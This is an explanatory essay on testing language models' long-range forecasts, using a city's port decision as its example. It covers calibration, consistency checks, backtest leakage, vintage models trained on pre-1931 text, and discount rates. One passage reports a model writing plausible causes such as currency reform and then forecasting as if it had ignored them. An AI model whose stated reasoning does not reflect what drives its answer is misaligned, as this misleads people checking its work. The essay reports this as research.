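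Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow even for the near future. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the outcomes, and those from DeepSeek v3.2 contained 61.5%. All the models gave wider ranges where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. They did worst when the true answer was above 100,000, as the port's traffic would be, with most models' ranges containing fewer than 65% of the outcomes. When the instructions left out the 90% target, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, so the city should state the level it wants.

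A model could pass the widening test by giving enormous ranges for every distant date. It could also widen its ranges for a bad reason, and there is evidence that this happens. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models forecast quantities such as treasury and population in a simulated strategy game. The score worked like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so it heavily penalized an absurdly high top end. More capable models scored better at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). They gave wider ranges than less capable models, mainly because they raised the top end along the growth trend while the bottom end stayed where it was. This helped when growth continued but led to huge errors when the trend broke.

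The more capable models looked better when the same forecasts were scored on a single yes-or-no threshold, so an ordinary forecasting benchmark would have missed the problem. The effect appeared again in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation, at horizons from weeks to four years. It didn't appear in simulated series that grew by a steady amount before crashing, or in influenza, where outbreaks overshoot less. A port growing at 3% a year is a mild case and may not show the effect. Still, the city should check both ends of the range and ask what would have to happen to reach each one before it feels reassured by the range's width.

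### Check that related answers fit together

Suppose the model gives a 25% chance that the main shipping line leaves by 2056, and a 60% chance that traffic halves if it does. The chance of both should then be 15%. If the model answers 25% when asked about both in a new conversation, we know without waiting until 2056 that at least one of the three answers is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that traffic halves and a 60% chance that it doesn't. Someone who sells it both bets at those prices collects 1.10 and pays out exactly 1.00 whatever happens. The researchers' version uses an automated market with a logarithmic rule, which treats errors near 0 and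 100% as more serious. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 this comes to about 0.01, and the researchers counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure.

They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had GPT-4o combine them into logically related sets, and put each question separately to eight models, with and without written reasoning. All the questions had resolved, so they could see whether inconsistent models were also inaccurate. The check on conditional probabilities from the shipping-line example worked best. Failures on it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For comparison, error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Checking that an event and its opposite add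 up to 100% didn't help on the news questions, where the correlation was −0.36. The sample of models was small, and better models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations may not hold for newer ones.

The researchers also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, to test forecasts before anyone knew the answers. GPT-4o failed 66% of the conditional checks and 49% of the checks on opposites. It failed only 7% of the checks that one event is at least as likely as another that guarantees it.

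That 7% offers limited reassurance, because horizon collapse passes this check. A model that gives 20% for 2031, 2036 and 2056 is consistent, even though its answers imply, implausibly, that nothing can go wrong with the port after 2031. The contradiction appears only if the city asks about the later years separately, as with the question that starts in 2036. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks.

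Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen of them for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various bands, with each question in a separate conversation. Their measure of inconsistency can be read as the smallest adjustment that would make a set of answers consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models were usually more accurate.

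Andrews and Sarkar also asked about days two, five and ten years away, and got averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 points. Inconsistency was higher than for the next day but didn't grow between two years and ten. This is one of very few measurements of language models at a ten-year horizon. But the questions were about a stock's return on a single day, so unlike the port question, a model could answer them without considering what might happen in the meantime.

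When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B all fourteen questions about a stock together, the inconsistency almost vanished, so the city should ask one question per conversation to see how the model normally behaves. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less consistent, so every version of a question should come with exactly the same background.

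Forcing a model to be consistent doesn't make it right. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions until they agreed. It became more consistent on the checks they had used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. (Asking the same question every few months gives another check, because a good forecaster's updates shouldn't drift in a direction that anyone could have predicted.)

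### Read the reasons

The remaining test is to have two people read the model's answers for 2031 and 2056 with the dates removed, without knowing which is which. For each cause the model mentions, they note the earliest year it could affect traffic and whether it acts directly or through somebody's response to an earlier change. If they can't tell which answer is about 2056, the model has probably given the same answer for both years.

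An answer about the port in 2031 should include contracts that end in 2030. An answer about 2056 might include ships that outgrow the channel, factories that move closer to their customers, and the indirect effects of such changes. For example, if the main shipping line leaves, the railway may cut its freight service and exporters may move their warehouses to another harbour, and the port may then struggle to attract a replacement. These effects take years to build up, so they matter much more at thirty years than at five.

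A forecast can be good without naming any late causes. The cautious forecast, which gave the port a 45% chance of doubling its traffic, named no causes at all. Its base rate came from what happened to comparable ports over thirty years, so it already includes the effects of late causes. Omitting them should count against a model only when it departs from the base rate or has no base rate to use.

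This is also the easiest test to cheat. Any current model can write a fluent page about automation and shifting trade routes, then give the same probability it would have given without it. Merrill and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 doing nearly this when it forecast Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" through currency reform, continued with "But following the trend", and gave central forecasts roughly seven million times too high. Someone checking its reasoning for possible breaks in the trend would have given it credit for mentioning currency reform.

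The remedy is to remove a cause and check whether the forecast changes. In the well-reasoned answer about doubling, the model gave a 25% chance that the main shipping line would leave, and a 55% chance of passing two million containers if it stayed. A tester can then tell the model, in a new conversation, that the line has signed a binding contract to stay until 2060. The forecast should rise from 44% to about 55%. If it stays at 44%, the forecast did not depend on the risk of the line leaving, even though the model gave that risk as a reason.

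### Do models anchor on the present?

No published benchmark measures horizon collapse directly. Benchmarks need questions with known outcomes, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that requiring questions to resolve within the evaluation period can skew which ones are selected. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) scores accuracy and confidence on 2,256 questions about whether or when an event will happen, or how large a quantity will be, but it doesn't test whether the answers change properly with the horizon. The evidence that models anchor on the present is therefore indirect, and nearly all of it comes from short horizons.

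*HouseholdBench* (2026), which tested predictions about households, found that three frontier models predicted the most common outcome, usually no change, too often. GPT-6 Astra did this the most, giving the most common answer in every case on five of nine tasks. The models overpredicted that outcome most in tasks such as predicting whether an unemployed person would have a job a month later. But a forecaster who must name one outcome, and knows that most unemployed people are still unemployed a month later, should answer "unemployed" nearly every time, so these answers don't necessarily show anchoring. Asking the models for probabilities would have been more informative.

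Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested how recent news changes a forecast. They gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. They then repeated the questions, adding up to ten news extracts from before each question's date. The news improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven questions.

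Karkar and Chopra's examples of how news misled the models are more useful than the totals. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. Given headlines about record highs, it predicted the opposite. The researchers call this recency bias. In another case, a model correctly judged it unlikely that American tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June, then reversed its forecast when given reports that they were likely to. A model also correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, until news extracts led it to treat the question as being about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

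These questions all had short horizons, for which recent news is often the best guide available, and the researchers didn't compare near dates with distant ones. A tester could easily adapt their method to the port by adding this week's shipping headlines to the questions about 2031 and 2056. Most headlines should move the nearer forecast more, so if both move by the same amount, the model is probably treating the two dates alike. The exception is news with permanent effects, such as approval of a bridge too low for large ships to pass under.

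*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), however, reports that larger models made largely rational forecasts for simulated series, while smaller models showed biases like those of people. This is hard to reconcile with the strategy-game result, in which the most capable models did worst at long horizons. Large models may forecast a series well when its rules stay the same, but do badly when growth accelerates and then breaks. A port's rules have plenty of time to change over thirty years.

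### What might cause it

One possible cause is an outdated picture of the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared the year a model states when asked with the year implied by its choice of verb tense. Telling a model that it was a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time and the implied year only 1.7% of the time. A model can apparently write that it is 2026 and still use the future tense for 2025. That error could easily give it the wrong starting level for the port's traffic, but it can't explain much of the flatness in long-range answers. If a model treats 2024 as the present, 2031 is seven years away instead of five, and 2056 is 32 years away instead of 30. A longer horizon should raise the probability.

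Another possible explanation is that models have read little about distant dates. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that many models, especially larger ones, judge the distance between years on a logarithmic scale centred on a reference year, and that text used to train models has a similar structure. On such a scale, the step from five years ahead to ten is almost two thirds as large as the step from ten to thirty, so later decades seem closer together. But judging how similar two years are is a different task from forecasting. When asked directly, the model tested in *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) rated far-future events as completely dissimilar to the present, so models don't seem to assume that the future resembles today.

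A habit of giving safe answers could produce the same symptoms. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and few people object to a forecast that things will stay much the same. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models gave more conservative probabilities than prediction markets did. It also found that some models beat the market when the outcome was still relatively far off, so their caution may have been justified.

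The habit of extending trends probably comes from more than one stage of training. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that pretraining builds the habit into a model's weights and that only changing those weights will remove it. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Both the larger size and the assistant training made forecasts worse when a growth trend broke.

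An experiment could distinguish between the three possible causes. It would use a set of questions like the one about the port and make three changes to their wording. Each change should help only if a particular cause is at work.

| Change to the question | Stale present | Little text about distant dates | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the port accurately as it is in 2026 | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
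| Add thirty-year histories of comparable ports | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Say that a program will score the answer and nobody will read it | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

A change "helps" if it moves the forecast hazard rate for 2036 to 2056 towards the rate in the records of comparable ports. The causes may act together, so the experimenter should run all eight combinations of the changes. Even then, the experiment won't fully separate the causes, because thirty-year histories also give a cautious model evidence for a bolder answer, and a model told that nobody will read its answer may still respond as if someone will. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would also miss another possible cause, which is that developers reward long-range forecasts years before anyone can know whether they were right, because changing the question can't undo that.

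## Testing models on decades that have already passed

Testing whether a model forecasts well over thirty years requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes, and outcomes from past decades are already known. In a backtest, a forecaster predicts events that have already happened but that it should not know about. For example, New York could tell a model that it is 1958 and ask where most of the city's cargo will come ashore in 1970. Suppose the model answers "New Jersey" and explains why the Manhattan piers don't suit containers. That answer would have been impressive from a planner in 1958, but it shows very little about a current model's ability to forecast, because the model was trained on text that describes what happened.

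### Telling a model to forget

Pretraining builds the training text into a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. An instruction to imagine that it is 1958 changes the question but leaves the parameters alone. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how little such an instruction achieves. They asked GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023, whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that growth had passed in about half of all quarters. They told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, worse than a coin flip. (Only a handful of such quarters existed when they ran the test, so the 40% is shaky, but bad luck can't plausibly explain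 a drop from 98%.)

They also argue that prompting can't fix this. A fair backtest from 1985 needs the answer a model would give if trained only on text up to 1985, but the experimenter gets the answer of a model trained on later text too. A correct answer could come from skill or from memory, and the experimenter can't tell which from the answer alone. A poor answer is just as uninformative, because the model may be playing the part of someone who doesn't know. After fine-tuning a model to forget, the experimenter still can't tell whether it has lost the information or learned to hide it.

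Hiding the names and dates in a question doesn't reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's call with investors, after replacing every name, number, place and date with a placeholder. The model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, and the date as the first quarter of 2018. It recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all their calls. A model would probably also recognise New York from a description of a big American harbour with ageing piers in the late 1950s.

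Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a simple way to test whether a model can ignore what it knows. In one example, they told the model to use nothing from after 15 May 2002 except a few statistics in the question, and asked it to forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year after the question's date. One version was dated 15 May 2005 and gave the lower bound of the interest rate as 3%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The other version gave the same figures but was dated 15 February 2030. A model that had set aside everything after 2002 should give the same spread of forecasts for both. They made this comparison for 80 starting dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 forecasts for each version, and none of the three models they tested passed.

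One answer from Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, shows why reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it remembered the outcome. For the 2005 version, it recalled how the central bank had raised rates in the 1990s, allowed for a quarter-point rise at each of eight meetings, and forecast 5.0%, which was exactly right. The model cited nothing from after 2002, so its argument could be a good forecast or an explanation built around a remembered number.

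A model might also fail the test simply by reacting oddly to years like 2030 because so much science fiction mentions them. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff close to the models' release and varied the stated date up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, so odd reactions to future years probably explain little of the failure.

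They point out a second problem, which would remain even if a model could forget outcomes. A current model has read a great deal about 2005, including speeches and policy debates that the question leaves out, but much less about the months just before its own release. A backtest set in 2005 therefore has the model forecast from a time it knows unusually well, while the city needs a forecast from 2026, which the model may barely know.

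Search tools expose models to more information from after the question date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. On 93 questions from 2025, a model that read only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as without searching and hardly better than answering 50% every time. When it read the pages with the most serious leaks, its score improved to 0.108.

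The leaks took several forms. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 was still being updated with new launches in 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. Leaks were more common for older questions, because websites had had longer to update their pages. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is discouraging for anyone planning a backtest from 1985, since almost every web page about 1985 was written long afterwards.

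*Hindcast* (2026), a backtest built on prediction markets, avoids the problem by searching monthly snapshots of Reddit, which don't change after they are captured. Even with that protection, searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. But Reddit only goes back to 2005, and a frozen archive doesn't remove what a model has already learned in training, so a backtest over several decades needs a model that has never read about those decades.

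### Building a model that stops in 1930

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. The largest so far seems to be talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The team trained it on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on works published through the end of 1930.

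All of this text was originally on paper, and software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, especially with old type. The team found that a model trained on the software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

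Later text also gets into the training data when libraries record wrong dates, or when modern editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. The talkie team trained a classifier to spot sequences of words that suggest later writing, and used it to filter out suspect documents.

At this point the model can only continue a piece of text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers normally train it on modern conversations, which would also teach it modern knowledge. The talkie team instead made questions and answers out of etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers that got better grades. This reintroduced some modern influence, and a smaller version of talkie wrote listicles after the training.

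Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules for TypewriterLM, the model they built in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. In its chat training, every answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models helped choose the examples and write some of the questions, but they did not write the answers.

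Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. These models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Other researchers, mostly interested in finance, have trained models with cutoffs for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest of these has only 4 billion parameters, but a model with a cutoff in 2000 can already be tested on questions about the next twenty-five years.

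### What surprise measures

The talkie team first tried to study foresight by measuring how surprising historical events were to the model, rather than by asking it for forecasts. They used nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day."

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, so it can go through an existing sentence and give a probability to each token that actually does. A token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise, because 1/8 = 2⁻³. Adding up the surprise of all the tokens and dividing by the length of the text gives

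bits per byte = −Σ ln p / (ln 2 × number of bytes),

where p is the probability of each token, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. If a 50-byte description carries 60 bits of surprise, it scores 1.2. If another of the same length carries 80 bits, it scores 1.6, which means that the model gave it a probability about a million times lower (2²⁰).

Levine and colleagues averaged the scores by decade. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025, adding each event's year to its description. They included a modern model, Llama 3.1, for comparison.

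| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (before chat training) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM (before chat training) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's surprise rose by the same proportion as talkie's, though its later events all fell within about two years of its cutoff, while talkie's stretched over 95 years. Llama's figure rests on only 38 events, but it suggests that much of the rise happens as soon as a model hasn't read about an event, however near the event is. This is a reason not to read talkie's curve as a measurement of foresight that fades over two or three decades and then disappears.

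Talkie's surprise climbed most in the 1950s and 1960s instead of jumping in 1931, and leaks of later text into its training data may be one reason. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier, smaller talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks like these make the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model than they should be, which produces a slow rise that looks just like the effect of foresight.

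Luo and colleagues tried to measure the leaks by asking the models about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the chat version of TypewriterLM trained on the most examples, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. These leaks are small, but a model may have absorbed enough about an event to assign it a higher probability without being able to describe it. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a periodical that began in 1882. A volume's catalogue date can be that of the first in its series, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

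Another problem is that new vocabulary also raises the surprise measure, which Gizmodo notes was inspired by work on how language changes over time. A model from 1930 will find a sentence about a "transistor" surprising whether or not it could have predicted better electronics. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) tested for this effect with small models trained on Polish text up to 1918. In matched sentences, vocabulary from after 1918 carried about 3.1 bits per byte more surprise than older vocabulary. If English behaved the same way, and new words made up 15% of each later description, they alone would add 0.15 × 3.1, or about 0.47 bits per byte, which equals talkie's entire rise in the table. The 15% is invented and may well be too high, but the curve doesn't show how much of the rise comes from vocabulary.

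Writing style affects a model's accuracy even when the facts stay the same. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

Vintage models are also weak. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin beat talkie on standard tests, even after they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, though the two were similar in basic language and arithmetic. Asked about the world of 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1929 already crossed the Atlantic in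 under five days, so talkie would have been more accurate if it had assumed no change. The error may come from the amount of older text in the training data. TypewriterLM's text, for example, comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so the world it treats as current may be decades older than 1913.

In response to a question about another world war, talkie generated the statement that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", followed by a warning of possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan did invade Manchuria in 1931, but one conversation proves little, and a model with leaked facts about the Second World War is poor evidence of whether anyone could have foreseen it.

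Some historians object to the approach. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, argue that published English text from before 1931 mostly represents white, male and elite writers, and that talkie presents those writers' prejudices as the voice of 1930. They show a response in which it refuses to let a black professor teach its child. They also complain that the team hasn't released its list of training sources and hasn't proved that talkie can predict anything.

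The narrow sources matter for forecasting as well as for history. A model that has read a lot by colonial officials and little by the people they governed has less evidence for predicting the end of European empires, one of the largest changes of the following decades. If it misses that change, the reason may be its sources rather than how predictable the change was. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in surprise on a different set of events, so the pattern seems solid, but Polay and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that it measures prediction.

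Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie in the summer of 2026 and to develop better tests of how forecasts worsen as the horizon lengthens. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a September study in which people questioned talkie and then guessed its moral judgements, still used the 13-billion-parameter version. Nobody seems to have published decade-by-decade forecasting scores for any vintage model.

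### Pairing true events with false ones

A better test would pair each true event with a plausible false one in nearly the same words. For New York, the pair might be:

- In 1970, most of New York's cargo comes ashore in New Jersey.
- In 1970, most of New York's cargo comes ashore in Manhattan and Brooklyn.

Every word in both sentences was familiar in 1930, so new vocabulary can't affect the result. If the true sentence has b₁ bits of surprise and the false one has b₂, the model's probability for the true one, given that one of them is true, is 1/(1 + 2^(b₁ − b₂)). With 52 bits for New Jersey and 50 for Manhattan and Brooklyn, the probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the Brier score for the pair is 0.64.

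*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to test how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. It compares the probability a model gives to an answer from a real text of the period with the probabilities it gives to wrong or anachronistic answers. On this measure, talkie scored best of the seven models listed. When models had to write their own answers, vintage models couldn't compete with commercial ones. A tester would therefore probably learn more about talkie's expectations by comparing probabilities than by asking it to chat about 1970.

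The model might still prefer "Manhattan and Brooklyn" simply because it has read the phrase more often. Replacing 1970 with 1931 in both sentences gives a way to check. Suppose that for 1931 the New Jersey sentence carries 4 bits more surprise than the other, and for 1970 only 2 bits more. The odds the model gives to New Jersey are then four times as high for the later date. If the gap were 4 bits for both dates, the model would be treating 1970 like next year, which is horizon collapse. (Text from before 1931 seldom mentions 1970, so a weak model may never have learned what such a distant date implies.)

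The tester should sort the pairs by decade and compare the model with a rule that nothing changes, which always picks the sentence that was true at the cutoff. The mix of pairs matters a great deal here. News archives record changes, so a test built from them would give this rule a terrible score and flatter any model that always bets on change. The test needs pairs in which things stayed as they were, such as Britain keeping its monarchy, in roughly the proportion that they really did. Invented results might look like this:

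| Decade | "Nothing changes" is right | "Everything changes" is right | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| 1950s | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 1970s | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 1990s | 35% | 65% | 50% |

The model's lead over the "nothing changes" rule grows from decade to decade, and by the 1990s it is 15 points. But in the 1990s the model does no better than a coin flip, and in the 1970s it only equals someone who bets on change every time. It beats both rules only in the 1950s. (Picking the better rule for each decade takes hindsight, which makes this a demanding comparison.)

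Even the lead in the 1950s might be due to chance, because many historical events share causes. A model that failed to expect the Second World War would probably also miss the division of Germany and much of what followed. Suppose the 1950s have 500 pairs, in groups of 50 that share a cause, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. By the standard formula, the 500 pairs carry as much information as about 46 independent ones (500/(1 + 49 × 0.2)). The margin of error on the model's 65% would then be about 14 percentage points either way, instead of 4. The error bars on the talkie team's chart may be too narrow for the same reason.

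False events are hard to write well because someone who knows what happened can easily make them sound slightly wrong, and a model could then pick the true event by its style. To check for this, the tester can run the pairs through a tiny model with almost no knowledge of the world. It should get about half of them right, and a much higher score would suggest that the style gives away the answer. The tester should also drop any event that the vintage model can describe when asked, because information about it probably leaked into the training data.

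Another drawback of testing a single model is that each decade lies at a fixed distance from its cutoff. If talkie did badly on the 1960s, the cause could be the thirty-year gap or something unusual about the 1960s. A family of models with different cutoffs, like Ranke-4B, could separate the two explanations. An event in 1960 is 47 years after a 1913 cutoff and 14 years after a 1946 one, so if distance makes forecasting hard, the model with the later cutoff should do clearly better on it.

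We have only one twentieth century to test on, however carefully we choose the pairs, so this test shares a weakness with the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders. If a vintage model gives a low probability to something that happened, the model may have been wrong, or the event may really have been unlikely.

### Worlds that can run again

A computer game can supply more than one history to test models on. In ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, computer players run rival civilizations in the strategy game Freeciv. The forecaster reads a report on the first 60 turns, with tables of each civilization's cities, treasury and technology, and then predicts the state of the world 30 to 210 turns later. The game then continues, so the forecasts can be scored immediately. No model can have read the outcome beforehand, because the game world is newly generated.

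Lee and colleagues report results for nine models with complete data. The models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210 turns. At 210 turns, they would have done better on average by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. When they forecast amounts, their error grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, so they understood the starting position but failed to work out what would follow.

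Testers can also use the game to score conditional forecasts, like the city's question about dredging the channel, because they can play out both futures. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and let the altered game continue. They report that all nine models made somewhat better forecasts on average when told about the change. These were small pilot tests with only two kinds of change.

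Replaying the same position many times with different random numbers would be a stronger test, which Lee and colleagues suggest as future work. If a civilization collapsed in 30 of 100 replays, a forecast of 30% would be about right, whatever happened in any single run.

It is less clear how well a model with a good score would reason about real ports. Across 30 models, scores on the yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on the part of ForecastBench that draws on real-world data. That is encouraging but moderate, and most of those real questions have short horizons. The turns of a game also don't correspond to years of history. In the tests so far, ten people answered a few of the questions and did about as well as someone spreading their guesses evenly over the possible answers, so there is no strong human score to compare the models with.

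The rules of Freeciv also stay the same throughout the game, and its computer players follow fixed programs. A war or a collapse can surprise a forecaster, but a technology that the game's designers left out can't. The planners who rebuilt New York's piers went wrong because the shipping container changed how ports worked, and a game can test for that kind of mistake only if its designers have already thought of the new technology.

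## Testing how far ahead a model's advice looks

A forecast for 2056 doesn't settle whether the city should build, so the city may also ask the model for advice. If the model recommends against the large terminal, it may have given the benefits of the 2040s too little weight or failed to identify them. The city can correct a wrong weight by telling the model which one to use, but an oversight is harder to correct because the city would have to ask about a consequence it may not have thought of either. Both mistakes can lead to the same advice, so they need separate tests.

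### Two ways to discount

Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Economists usually describe it with one of two curves. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each year of delay. A reward r that arrives after t years is worth

V = r/(1 + d)ᵗ,

where d is the yearly discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is worth

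V = r/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means a steeper fall. The value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Researchers typically use this second curve to describe how people choose.

The two curves can be almost identical over a few years but far apart over thirty. If d and k are both 5% a year, a $100 million benefit five years away is worth $78 million today on the exponential curve and $80 million on the hyperbolic one. For the earlier $30 million terminal, whose single $100 million benefit comes thirty years later, in 2056, the values are $23 million and $40 million, so the terminal is worth building only under the hyperbolic curve. A test that stops at five years could barely distinguish two models that would give the city opposite advice.

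A hyperbolic discounter's preferences also change as dates approach. With k at 0.25 a year, $120 in a year is worth $96 today, so it prefers $100 now. Offered $100 in ten years or $120 in eleven, it prefers to wait, because it values them at $29 and $32 today. When the tenth year comes, it will switch to the $100. A model that discounts this way might advise the city to save for dredging in the 2030s, then advise it to spend the money on something else when the 2030s arrive.

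A model can reasonably discount future outcomes, but it makes a mistake when it uses a weight that the user wouldn't choose, or when the weight depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

### Money now or more money later

The usual test of time preference is a choice between some money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) had sixteen models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question twenty times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. They found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The table gives five of these rates and shows what each would mean for the port if it held for thirty years. Nobody has tested whether the rates hold over that period.

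| Model | Implied yearly rate | Value today of $100 million in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $33 million |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $24 million |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $21 million |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | $14 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $4 million |

If the terminal cost $30 million, only GPT-5 mini and o4-mini would clearly recommend building it. For GPT-4.1, at 4.1%, the costs and benefits would be almost equal, and the other thirteen models would recommend against building. A difference of a few percentage points has little effect over one year but can reverse the recommendation over thirty.

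Newer models were not always more patient. The rate for Claude Sonnet fell from 11.4% in version 3.5 to 6.8% in version 4.5, while Gemini Pro's rose from 5.4% to 11.3% between versions 2.5 and 3. But newer models did tend to be more consistent, meaning that a single interest rate explained their choices better. Adding a name for the user, with 36 names tried, made no significant difference. (All sixteen models came out before December 2025, so today's models may have different rates.)

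The most useful result for the city comes from a side experiment. Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted and offered sums close to the point of indifference, where mistakes are easiest. Every model they tested this way chose correctly at least 94% of the time. A city that knows its discount rate should therefore state it rather than rely on whatever rate the model would otherwise apply.

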